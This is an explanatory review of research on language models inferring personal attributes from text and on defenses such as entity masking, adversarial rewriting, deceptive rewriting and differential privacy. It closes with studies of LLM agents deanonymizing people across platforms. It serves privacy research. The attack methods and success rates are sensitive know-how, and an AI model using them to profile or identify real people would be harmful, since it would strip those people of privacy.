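# Defenses against attribute inference by language models: text anonymization and model refusals

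## Masking names and numbers: the standard defense up to 2023, and why inference gets past it

Attribute inference means deducing a personal fact about a writer, such as age, home town, income or sex, from text that may not state it. Researchers have built programs for this since the 2000s, mostly to guess age and gender, and most of these programs needed a large set of labeled examples for each kind of text. Large language models don't need these examples, and can often correctly infer where a stranger lives from the stranger's forum comments. To prevent this, a writer or publisher can change the text before anyone else sees it, and the company that runs the model can make it decline the request. Masking, the oldest way of changing the text, was the standard defense up to 2023.

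*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a short comment that names no place but from which a model can infer where the writer lived. The writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and recalls having "walked just by there to see it live after my final exams". The left shark was a dancer in a shark costume at the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, and a person who could walk there after an exam probably lived in the area.

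Earlier research on privacy in language models mostly studied memorization rather than inference. Models store some passages of their training text and can repeat them word for word when a prompt starts the right way. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out that this can expose only what the training data contained. Inference works on any text in the prompt, including text written after the model was trained, so cleaning up the training data doesn't prevent it.

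A direct identifier, such as a full name, an e-mail address or an ID number, singles out a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, town or job, does so only in combination with others. A few facts such as location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population individually. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy statute, covers both kinds of identifier by defining personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Text therefore counts as anonymous only if it no longer relates to anyone identifiable, which removing names does not guarantee.

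### How a scrubber works

A scrubber is software that finds listed kinds of personal data in text and masks or replaces them. A typical example is Microsoft's Presidio, an openly available toolkit. It looks for "entities", and Microsoft defines an entity as "a span of text that can be used to directly identify an individual". Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) lists entities such as credit card numbers, e-mail addresses, bank accounts and the national ID numbers of several countries. It also lists place names, dates, and nationality or religious and political groups, so Presidio catches some quasi-identifiers if the text spells them out.

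Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* uses an example sentence in which Bart Simpson gives his name, credit card number and phone number. Presidio compares the text with a set of patterns, and the card's sixteen digits match one of them. Many harmless digit strings would match it too, so Presidio gives the match a confidence score of only 0.3 out of 1. It then runs a checksum, an arithmetic test of whether the last digit follows from the others, as it does in a genuine card number. The number passes, and Presidio raises the score to 1.0.

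Names have no fixed pattern, so Presidio detects them with named-entity recognition, which uses a statistical model trained on labeled text to identify words that are likely to name people, places or organizations. It marks "Bart Simpson" as a person with a score of 0.85. Nearby words can also raise the score of a doubtful match. The phone number scores 0.5 on its pattern alone, but the word "phone" before it raises the score to 0.85.

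The operator sets the minimum score at which Presidio reports a detection. According to Microsoft, the default is 0, so every detection goes on to the next stage. A higher threshold leaves more harmless text unchanged but misses more personal data, a trade-off that Microsoft acknowledges for any detection method. The second stage then changes the text. By default, it replaces the detected words with a label for the type of entity, such as PHONE_NUMBER. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* also describes options to delete the words, cover them with asterisks, hash them (turn them into a scrambled code), or encrypt them so that someone with the key can restore them.

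On the front page of the *Presidio* documentation, Microsoft says the tool provides "fast identification and anonymization modules". It also warns that, because detection is automatic, there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information", and advises users to add other protections. This warning concerns missed entities, but the left shark comment would be just as revealing if Presidio found every entity.

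Microsoft also sells a service through Azure, its cloud platform, that uses a predictive model to "identify, categorize, and redact" sensitive information in customers' documents, including health information, according to Microsoft's *Supported Personally Identifiable Information (PII) entity categories*. The service also seems to check the format of some categories. In *What is the logic behind detecting the PII for country spefic ?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Khan (2025) reported that it detected an invented Portuguese citizen card number only when the check digits were correct. Staab and colleagues describe Azure's service as covering everything that Presidio does, with finer control, and researchers have generally treated it as the baseline that new methods should outperform.

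### A score that rewarded half a job

How well a scrubber appears to work depends on the measure used. The usual measure is recall, the share of personal details in a text that the software finds. For free text, human annotators first mark every revealing stretch of words, called a span. Span recall is the share of those spans that the scrubber masked.

That works well enough for phone numbers, but it fails when two clues point to the same fact. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment that begins "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". If a scrubber masks only one of these sentences, its recall is about one half, which overstates the protection because a reader can still get the writer's age from the other. The second sentence states the age. A reader who sees only the first, but knows that the iPhone came out in 2007, can work out the year of birth to within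 a year or so and then use the date of the comment to estimate the age.

They instead test the masked text by attacking it. A language model, called the attacker model, reads the masked version and guesses each attribute. Attacker accuracy is the share of true attributes it gets right, so lower is better. The half-masked comment in the iPhone example gets no credit, because the attacker still finds the age. Annotators also don't have to mark spans, which helps with text like the left shark comment, where it is hard to say which words to mark.

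A low success rate holds only for the attacker tested, and a stronger model, or one with background knowledge about the writer, may do better. The rate also won't fall to zero even for perfectly anonymized text, because an attacker that knows nothing will still guess a writer's sex correctly about half the time.

### The first tests

Measuring an attacker's accuracy requires texts whose writers' attributes are known. In 2023 Staab and colleagues built such a collection, PersonalReddit, from 520 randomly sampled public profiles on the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each label they noted how certain they were and, on a scale from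 1 to 5, how hard it was to infer. They did not check the labels with the Reddit users, so a "correct" inference in these experiments is one that agrees with a careful human reader.

The answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the human readers were reasonably sure of. Agreement was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). The readers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while GPT-4 had only the text. GPT-4 was also about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The models in the study seldom refused the task. A check for memorization found only a few common web addresses and quotations, so GPT-4 was inferring the answers.

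The team then ran the comments through Azure's service with aggressive settings. It masked with asterisks any location, address, person, organization, event, date, age, number or sum of money that it detected with a confidence above 0.4, including words like "husband". The team scored only the five attributes that the service had categories for. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86% before masking.

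The breakdown by difficulty explains a good deal of this.

| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4 on original text | GPT-4 after Azure masking | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

Masking works best at level 1, where the writer more or less states the fact, and helps less as the reader has to reason more. Level 4 is an exception because those cases tend to depend on looking something up, such as the name of a local event, and masking replaces that name with asterisks. The last row deserves little weight because the drop is a single inference, from nine correct answers out of 13 to eight.

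A year later Staab and colleagues repeated the test across all eight attributes on the 426 PersonalReddit profiles of up to about 700 words. Azure masking reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 86.7% to 66.3%. This comparison is slightly unfair to Azure, since the eight attributes include sex, education and relationship status, which had no category of their own in the first test. Masking worked better on location. GPT-4 still got the location right 59.2% of the time when the true answer was a country, but 24.6% when it was a city, which is still high for text with its place names masked. A city narrows the field much more than a country does, so masking did more good where the risk of identification was greater.

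The clues that masking misses are mostly ones that take knowledge about the world to interpret. In one example from 2023, a writer complained about a "nasty intersection" on the way to work where they get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there make hook turns and drivers in most other places have never heard of them. Lists of entities to mask don't include traffic maneuvers, and adding them would still leave regional snacks or slang in other comments. Before anybody ran these tests, Brown, Lee and colleagues had argued in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that nobody can write the specification a scrubber for free text would need, because whether a phrase is private depends on context outside the text. They concluded that sanitization may lower the risk to some unknown extent but cannot support a claim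 that privacy is preserved.

### Masked records in bulk

With Reddit comments, a reader examines one person's posts at a time. When hospitals and technology companies release thousands of masked documents for research, a related risk is that someone who already knows a little about one of the people could find that person's record and learn the rest. Linking an anonymous text to a particular person is called deanonymization, and here its purpose is attribute inference.

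In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who already knows a few facts about a person. They used two collections of documents. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a short profile of a fictional patient. WildChat holds real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The team split each original document into individual claims and gave the attacker three at random, reworded, to represent what an acquaintance might know. A search program looked for the masked document that best matched them. A language model then graded how much of the original document's content the attacker could learn from the match.

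Without masking, the search found the right document 92% of the time in MedQA and 97% in WildChat. Azure masking lowered those rates to 79% and 82%. The share of information the attacker could recover fell from 85% to 74% in both collections. The three claims alone revealed only 20% of a MedQA profile and 35% of a WildChat conversation. When GPT-4o, a stronger model, graded the MedQA results, the recoverable share after masking was higher, at 82%.

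The 74% measures what an attacker gains after finding the right record, not how often Azure fails at the job it was built for. Most of a patient profile is symptoms and test results, and removing those would leave nothing worth releasing. Azure kept the profiles useful. A model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly from masked profiles, compared with 69% from the originals and 44% with no profile. But the symptoms, habits and recent job loss left in a profile are enough for an attacker to find the right record.

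Xin and colleagues also found that an older, standard privacy measure based on shared wording was badly misleading here. On MedQA, it gave Azure's output a privacy score of 0.73 out of 1, but it gave the unmasked profiles 0.71. Because the attacker's clues were reworded, a word-matching search could not connect them to the right record, and the measure counted those failed matches as privacy.

Other methods leaked less. In adversarial anonymization, a model rewrites the text in rounds, guided by what an attacker model could infer from it. This cut the recoverable share of information to 47% in MedQA and 54% in WildChat. The strongest protection came from replacing the real documents with artificial ones generated under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the output. Even at the loosest limit tested, only about 10% of the MedQA information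 was recoverable. But a model given those artificial profiles answered 42% of the exam questions correctly, fewer than it did with no profile.

### Can writers spot the clues themselves?

In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) found that 240 people in the United States were only a little better than chance at judging whether a model could infer something personal from snippets of text. Writers may therefore miss clues that software misses, such as the hook turn. The participants also said how much the possible inferences worried them and tried to rewrite the snippets to prevent them.

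Participants' rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases. That was better than Rescriber, a recent tool that sanitizes text for users, but worse than ChatGPT, which did the same rewriting task. Participants used paraphrasing most often, but it was the least effective technique. This makes sense, since a model can still infer the location from a hook turn described in other words. Participants did better when they made the detail more abstract or ambiguous. A writer might, for example, replace the nasty intersection with a slow stretch of the drive to work. But the writer first has to notice which detail reveals the information, and participants found that hard.

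## Rewriting against an inferring model: the method of Staab and colleagues

A language model can find revealing details that writers miss. When GPT-4 inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn, its explanation showed which words to change. Staab and colleagues built a rewriting method on this idea, posted it in February 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Their method is the original form of adversarial anonymization, which left less recoverable personal information than Azure masking in later tests by Xin and colleagues.

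### The loop

The user chooses a set of attributes to hide, such as age and location. The original text is t₀. In round i, the attacker model reads the current text tᵢ and tries to infer each attribute, producing a set of inferences Aᵢ. A second model, the anonymizer, receives tᵢ and Aᵢ and writes the next version, tᵢ₊₁. The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of the chosen attributes (Aᵢ is empty) or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Neither model receives the earlier versions, so the attacker has only the information available to a reader of the current text.

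The same language model can be both the attacker and the anonymizer, with different instructions for each. Staab and colleagues ask the attacker to write out its reasoning, make three guesses, and rate its certainty from 1 (a guess based only on bias) to 5 (clear evidence in the text). They tell the anonymizer to change as little as possible and to generalize without inventing anything. For example, the anonymizer may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I".

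Here is an invented comment, as an illustration:

> I just got off a twelve-hour night on the ward, and the streetcar got stuck behind the Caribana crowds again. My husband saved me a butter tart, so I forgive this city.

In the first round, the attacker infers that the writer lives in Toronto, because Caribana is the old name of the city's Caribbean carnival. It also infers that the writer is married, works in a hospital and is probably a woman. The anonymizer then writes:

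> Just off a long night at work, and the streetcar got stuck behind the festival crowds again. My partner saved me a butter tart, so I forgive this city.

In the second round the carnival is gone, but butter tarts are a Canadian pastry and Toronto is the Canadian city best known for its streetcars. The attacker still guesses Toronto, and the anonymizer tries again:

> Just off a long night at work, and the ride home got stuck behind the crowds again. Someone saved me a dessert, so I forgive this city.

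The attacker now has little evidence of the location, though it may still guess that "someone" is a partner. The rewrite also makes the comment duller.

A synthetic example from Staab and colleagues shows how their method differs from masking. In it, a school principal in Cape Town writes about beer. Azure masked "Belgian" and "students" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for yes, and GPT-4 guessed South Africa. Their anonymizer replaced "yebo" with "indeed" and removed the mention of a coastal sunset, and GPT-4 then guessed the United States, Canada or Australia.

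Progress from round to round can be uneven. In another example, a 45-year-old recalls high school fashions from the late 1980s. GPT-4's middle guess for the writer's age was 44 on the original text, 40 after one round and 45 after two. It fell to 32 only in the third round, when the anonymizer removed the mentions of neon windbreakers and shoulder pads.

The method's effectiveness also depends on the list of attributes the anonymizer is given. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the loop drastically cut the risk of re-identification when the anonymizer knew exactly which attributes mattered, but did worse with a noisy or generic list.

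### Results on Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues tested the method on the same 426 PersonalReddit profiles and eight attributes used to test Azure masking. The final attacker was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores measure the method against the best model of its time. When GPT-4 also did the rewriting, attacker accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five, compared with 66.3% after Azure masking.

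They measured utility as the average of three scores between 0 and 1. GPT-4 gave the first two by rating the new text's readability and how well it kept the original meaning, each on a scale of 1 to 10 that was then rescaled. The third, ROUGE-1, measures how many individual words the two texts share. ROUGE-1 favors Azure, which leaves most words unchanged, over the anonymizer, which rephrases. Azure's utility still averaged only 0.76, and GPT-4's rewrites stayed above that even after five rounds.

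To test whether GPT-4 needs an attacker's help to anonymize text well, Staab and colleagues ran it for five rounds with the same instructions but without the attacker's inferences. Attacker accuracy ended about 10 points higher than with the full loop. Two rounds with feedback gave more privacy and more utility than five rounds without it. Dipper, a model that only paraphrases, hardly improved privacy and damaged the text considerably. Wang and Feamster's participants had the same experience with paraphrasing.

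For location, the results depend on how precise the true answer is.

| True answer | Azure masking | Rewriting, 1 round | Rewriting, 2 rounds | Rewriting, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 24.6% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| State | 14.3% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Country | 59.2% | 61.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |

Rewriting almost eliminated correct guesses of cities, where a leak would do the most harm. Like masking, it worked less well for countries. One round did slightly worse than masking, and the third round added nothing. Many small details reveal a person's country, such as slang, spelling and the word they use for a bar. An attacker with no clues can also guess the United States and often be right on an American site.

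The advantage over masking was smaller on more regular text. On patient profiles from MedQA, the medical exam questions that Xin and colleagues also used, attacker accuracy was 63.1% after one round of rewriting by GPT-4o and 64.1% after masking by Azure. A model answered about 81% of the exam questions correctly from either version. A second round of rewriting lowered attacker accuracy to 52.3%, but correct answers fell to 77.6%. These profiles usually state the patient's age and sex explicitly near the beginning, which makes them easier for a scrubber to remove.

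### What human readers thought

Because GPT-4 had written, attacked and graded the texts, Staab and colleagues also collected human ratings. Fifty native English speakers rated 200 anonymized versions of synthetic comments, half produced by Azure and half by the first three rounds of GPT-4 rewriting. Each participant first judged the anonymized text alone, then saw the original and judged how much of its meaning the anonymized version kept. Five people rated each text, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team took the median score.

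Readability was 0.89 for the rewrites and 0.38 for the Azure texts, whose asterisks often forced readers to guess. The scores for meaning were 0.73 and 0.47, respectively. The participants considered 93% of the rewrites usable for taking part in an online discussion, but only 37% of the Azure texts.

The rewrites' mean scores are lower than their medians, which can hide a minority of low ratings. The means are 0.80 for readability, 0.68 for meaning and 0.80 for usability, still well above Azure's on all three. GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the human readers did, especially to Azure, so the main experiment probably understates how much better the rewrites read.

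The meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. In one comment, the writer compared growing up in Stockholm with life in a Colorado farm town. In the anonymized version, the writer recalled that "growing up in one place was a whole different ballgame than another". Nobody rated the texts from the fourth and fifth rounds, so the human scores don't cover the texts that produced the 41.6% figure.

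### Why the attacker was still right so often

After five rounds of rewriting, GPT-4's guesses were still 41.6% accurate, but it gave more than 80% of them a certainty of only 1 or 2. If only guesses with a certainty of 3 or more count, accuracy drops to 7.7%. For sex, 11 of 216 guesses reached that level, and all 11 were correct. GPT-4 was also right in 66% of the cases where it guessed sex with a certainty of 1. That is better than a coin flip, but it could simply mean that most of the writers were of the same sex.

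Staab and colleagues also read the 23 cases in which GPT-4 was still confident after three rounds. In nearly all of them, the topic of the comment revealed the attribute. Ten concerned sex, in comments on topics such as giving birth or using contraception made for one sex. Seven concerned relationship status, mostly in recent stories about dating, and five concerned education, mostly in complaints about college courses. A human editor could not hide these facts either without deleting most of the comment.

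Anonymization is harder to judge when the evidence is a stereotype. For example, a woman discusses which shade of lipstick she likes, and the attacker correctly guesses that she is a woman even though the anonymizer has removed every mention of her sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether the anonymizer has failed in this case.

One argument that such an inference does not violate privacy comes from a dispute about the US census. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) consider a smoker, Mr. S. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk of cancer is high, because medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer. That research was done before he was born and used no information about him, so the researchers cannot have violated his privacy. By the same reasoning, the link between lipstick and women is general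 knowledge, and the attacker would make the same guess about a man who wrote the same words.

But the argument defends people who publish the general pattern. It applies much less to revealing that Mr. S smokes, the fact that connects the pattern to him. The woman's comment reveals a fact of that kind, and without it the attacker would have no reason to connect her with lipstick. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test for tools that screen messages before people send them, takes the opposite position from the census argument: "A biased inference still constitutes a privacy risk".

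Such guesses can also harm the people they get wrong. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which the volunteers stated facts such as their age or gender. An open-weight model, Llama 3.3, then identified 89% of the men correctly but only 50% of the women. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. People who fit such stereotypes lose some privacy, while those who don't may receive advertisements or face decisions based on a wrong guess.

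*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the text adds to what an attacker would guess anyway. Its formula is (p − π) / (1 − π), where π is the probability the attacker assigns to the true answer before reading the text and p is the probability afterwards. If the true answer is "female" and the attacker's probability rises from 50% to 75% after reading a comment, the score is 0.5, or halfway to certainty. Negative results count as zero. Attacker accuracy, by contrast, includes correct guesses that could have been made without the text. Sex accounts for 244 of the 863 labels in the PersonalReddit test, so coin flips on that attribute alone would contribute about 14 of the 41.6 points of accuracy.

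Even with this correction, text that misleads the attacker can score as private. Duong and colleagues built an editor that swapped words for the opposite sex, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". Both their own score and plain attacker accuracy rated its medical texts the most private, because the attacker was usually wrong. Once they told the attacker about the swap, the average probability it gave the true sex rose from 25% to 77%. The rule that "husband" may become "partner" but not "wife" should prevent most such edits, provided the anonymizer follows it.

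How much the remaining guesses matter depends on who is guessing. An uncertain guess about a writer's sex does little to help someone identify that writer, but an advertiser sorting millions of accounts can profit from guesses that are right two times in three.

### Whether the defense keeps pace with the attack

As language models improve, they get better at inferring attributes, so the threat grows every year. Staab and colleagues argue that the defense improves too, because the anonymizer relies on the same ability. They compared five sizes of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model offered a better combination of privacy and utility than the smaller ones, and GPT-4 did better than all of them.

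This is good evidence that stronger models make better anonymizers, but weaker evidence that defenses improve as fast as attacks, because the attacker was GPT-4 throughout. An attacker can also return to a comment years later with a better model than any that existed when the writer posted it.

The team also tested other attackers on GPT-4's rewrites. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model inferred less than GPT-4, so testing against a weak attacker would make a text look safer than it is. Claude 3 Opus and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agreed closely with GPT-4 for four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated its success at anonymizing by about 4 points. It seems to have focused on the clues it would have used itself and left some that another model could use. More recent attackers can also search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports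 that such attackers still identified the speakers in 10 to 12 of 53 interview transcripts rewritten with this method, compared with 26 to 40 after name masking.

Staab and colleagues accept that their method gives no guarantee against stronger attackers. They also acknowledge that using GPT-4 as the anonymizer requires the writer to send the unprotected text to OpenAI. Running a model on the writer's own hardware avoids this. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters came close to GPT-4's results, but it is too large for most home computers. The team therefore used examples from the larger Llama to train a compressed 8-billion-parameter version as the attacker. With the ordinary small model doing the rewriting, the pair came much closer to the large model's performance than the small model did alone.

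Rewriting also costs more than masking. With GPT-4, one round for a comment of about 100 tokens (roughly 70 words) cost up to 3.5 cents. The small Llama model could do all five rounds for about a fifth of a cent. Many comments don't need five rounds, since half of GPT-4's guesses had a low certainty of 1 or 2 after the first. Writers know their own attributes, so they can stop as soon as the attacker's guess is wrong or uncertain, and keep more of what they wrote.

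## What rewriting costs in meaning, and how it holds up against stronger models

An anonymizer may remove details that readers need. Suppose someone asks a forum whether a landlord in Ontario can keep a deposit. Changing "Ontario" to "my area" hides the location, but nobody can answer the question without it. Staab and colleagues' loop gives the anonymizer a list of attributes to hide and instructs it to change as little as possible, but doesn't account for the comment's purpose. Later methods try to be more selective about what they remove.

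### Choosing what to give up

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the writer's purpose. In its method, IntentAnony, a model first labels the purposes of a text, such as sharing information or expressing oneself. For each attribute, the model then collects the clues that together point to it and sets a limit on how much the text may still reveal. Finally, it rewrites the text, removing clues that don't serve the purpose and keeping the others, in vaguer form if necessary. In the landlord question, it would probably keep "Ontario" but remove a passing mention of the writer's graduation year.

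The team compared IntentAnony with the original loop, running both on DeepSeek-V3.2. On one set of Reddit-style texts, the two methods protected privacy about equally well, but IntentAnony kept more utility (0.92 against 0.79). Attacker accuracy fell from 65.0% to 35.3% with IntentAnony and to 36.5% with the loop. On SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic Reddit comments, IntentAnony again kept more utility (0.92 against 0.72), but the attacker was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the loop. The biggest difference was in occupation, which the attacker inferred correctly in 33.8% of cases after IntentAnony and 12.7% after the loop.

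The utility score includes two measures of shared wording, which give lightly edited text higher scores. On meaning alone, the gap on SynthPAI is smaller, 0.98 to 0.85. The method also deliberately leaves some leaks in place, and if the model misidentifies the purpose, it may keep a detail that the writer wanted to hide.

Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to interview transcripts. Before any rewriting, a model names the interview's main topic and lists what to keep in detail and what to generalize. It also looks for phrases or combinations of phrases that someone could search for online to find the speaker.

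Text can also lose meaning when writers run the loop on their own computers, usually with a small model. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, ran the loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it reduced expressive comments to vague summaries. They call this "utility collapse" and blame the loop's greedy strategy, which responds to every inference with another edit. Small models often infer things that the text doesn't support, and the anonymizer then removes harmless details to prevent these "ghost leaks".

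Duan and colleagues define the price of privacy in a round of rewriting as ΔC / ΔP, where ΔC is the drop in utility and ΔP is the drop in attacker accuracy. When only ghost leaks remain, ΔP is close to zero but each edit still removes some meaning, so the price rises without limit. A rational anonymizer would stop once the price exceeded the value of the extra privacy.

Their method adds a third role, the arbitrator, between the attacker and the anonymizer instead of calculating this trade-off, because small models are poor at such fine numerical judgments. The arbitrator checks each inference against the text and rates its validity as high, medium, low or invalid. It passes on only the inferences it judges to be real leaks, and if there are none, the loop stops. The same small model can play all three roles, since checking a claim is easier than producing a correct one.

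Another option is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. SEAL (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) trains a small model on a larger model's rewrites over several rounds, first to imitate them and then to prefer the better versions. Duan and colleagues retested SEAL alongside their own method and trained a simpler version that only imitates. The table shows their results on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker. Utility here is the average of scores for being readable, preserving meaning and not inventing anything.

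| Method | Rewriting model | Attacker accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | – | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| Original loop | Llama, 8 billion | 19.5% | 0.73 |
| Loop with arbitrator | Llama, 8 billion | 21.3% | 0.88 |
| Original loop | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% | 0.83 |
| Loop with arbitrator | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.9% | 0.92 |
| SEAL | Llama, 8 billion | 17.9% | 0.46 |
| Imitation only | Llama, 8 billion | 29.4% | 0.97 |

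With the small Llama, the arbitrator restored more than half of the lost utility and raised attacker accuracy by less than 2 points. It also helped the much larger DeepSeek, which suggests that the loop itself encourages excessive editing. But Duan and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, twice as many as Staab and colleagues did, so more damage could build up.

SEAL gave the most privacy in the table, but its utility was very low. Duan and colleagues think the small model learned to keep removing clues but not when to stop. The imitation-only version left too much in. The SEAL figures come from a team with a competing method, so they are weaker evidence than a neutral comparison would be.

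Five readers, who each judged 50 examples, also preferred the texts produced with the arbitrator 88.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the plain loop. In a separate check against human judgments, the Llama arbitrator identified 95% of the genuine leaks, but only 58% of the inferences it accepted were genuine, so it still causes some unnecessary edits.

### Planting a false answer

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence for a wrong answer, whereas the methods above try to leave the attacker with less evidence. The user chooses a false value for the attribute, or the program picks one at random. A model then tries to infer the attribute from the text. If it infers the true value, an anonymizer rewrites the text to suggest the false one, and the process repeats until the guess is wrong. For example, the anonymizer might change "I was 9 when the first iPhone came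 out" to "I was already working when the first iPhone came out."

On the synthetic Reddit conversations, IncogniText cut attacker accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while the original loop with the same rewriting model, Microsoft's small Phi-3, cut it only to 43.2%. More than 80% of the texts needed just one rewrite. On 196 real Reddit posts in which people disclosed facts about themselves, IncogniText cut accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, compared with 40.8% for the loop. The 7.2% result probably makes IncogniText look more effective than it is, because Phi-3 also served as the attacker. When other models rewrote the texts, attacker accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%.

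The drawback of IncogniText is that it adds false statements to the text. In the comparison by Duan and colleagues, only about a third of its rewrites were free of invented information, and utility was 0.63. Frikha and colleagues reply that writers want these inventions because they mislead the attacker. That may be true of a joke about one's age, but false details serve someone seeking medical advice poorly.

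Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026) object in *Sanitization or Deception?* that making an attacker guess wrong is different from removing information. In their example, a new parent writes, "We've been blessed with our first baby child", which suggests an age of about 25 to 30. Removing "first baby" widens the plausible range to 25 to 40 and leaves the attacker less certain. Rewriting the sentence to mention having a child during "my senior mid-term examination" makes the attacker confident that the writer is in their early twenties. Both edits make the attacker less accurate, but Paudel and colleagues count only the first as privacy, because a confident wrong guess can also harm the writer.

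To distinguish hiding an attribute from suggesting a false one, the researchers measured the attacker's confidence as well as its accuracy. Three models rewrote synthetic Reddit comments under separate instructions for each approach. Llama 3.3 then guessed the attribute and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers combined the results into logarithmic scores that also account for what the topic alone reveals. When these scores are converted back into ordinary proportions, they show that GPT-4.1's attempts to hide a writer's sex lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 37% and its confidence by about 16%. Its misleading rewrites lowered accuracy by about 79% but confidence by only about 4%.

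This supports the main argument, that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attacker is uncertain or deceived. But Paudel and colleagues overstate the result when they say that deception significantly increased confidence. They base this on tests that failed to find a decrease, which doesn't show an increase. They also tested their own misleading instructions rather than IncogniText, and the attacker's stated confidence may not be reliable.

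Whether deception is acceptable depends on what the writer wants. A person hiding from a stalker may be glad to send them to the wrong city. But the protection may not last if the attacker knows the method. Duong and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the pronouns were swapped can reverse their guess about the writer's sex. A false city chosen at random is harder to undo, because an attacker who knows it is false still has many other cities to consider.

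Unlike the other methods, differentially private rewriting offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that, for any two original texts, the probability of producing a particular output differs by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. This limit holds against any attacker, including future models, but it doesn't guarantee that a given attribute stays hidden, and a large ε allows almost any leak. Frikha and colleagues tested DP-BART, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of the text, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,500. At 2,500, the text hardly changed, and the attacker was still right 62.5% of the time. At 1,000, the attacker's accuracy fell to 27.8%, but the text lost most of its meaning. In the 2025 comparison by Duan and colleagues, a version of DP-BART scored 7.6 out of 10 for readability and 2.7 for meaning, compared with 9.8 and 7.1 for the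 small Llama with an arbitrator. It also gave less privacy, with attacker accuracy at 26.5%.

### Attackers that name the writer

Deanonymization differs from attribute inference, but a name often leads to a public profile that lists the person's job, town and education.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker trying to match a person's LinkedIn profile to their account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, so they knew the correct matches. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The attacker then had to find each person among about 89,000 accounts.

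Models summarized each profile and account as a short biography. A search program converted the biographies into numerical representations of their meaning and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model chose the best match or none, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, checked the choice and gave a confidence score. The attacker could make fewer mistakes by ignoring matches below a chosen score.

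With the cutoff set so that 90% of the reported matches were correct (90% precision), the attacker found about 55% of the people (recall). At 99% precision, it still found 45%. An older method that compared fixed features, such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1% at either level. A larger pool of candidates offered little protection. Recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, only 13 points higher than with 89,000.

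These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the rate of wrong matches to be similar for other users. The model removed only direct identifiers from the biographies, which could still include a career history. The experiment therefore shows that removing names and links is a weak defense, but it does not test adversarial anonymization.

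In a separate test, the team gave an AI agent with web search a description of each of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It correctly named 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per person.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested protections against such agents. They created 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

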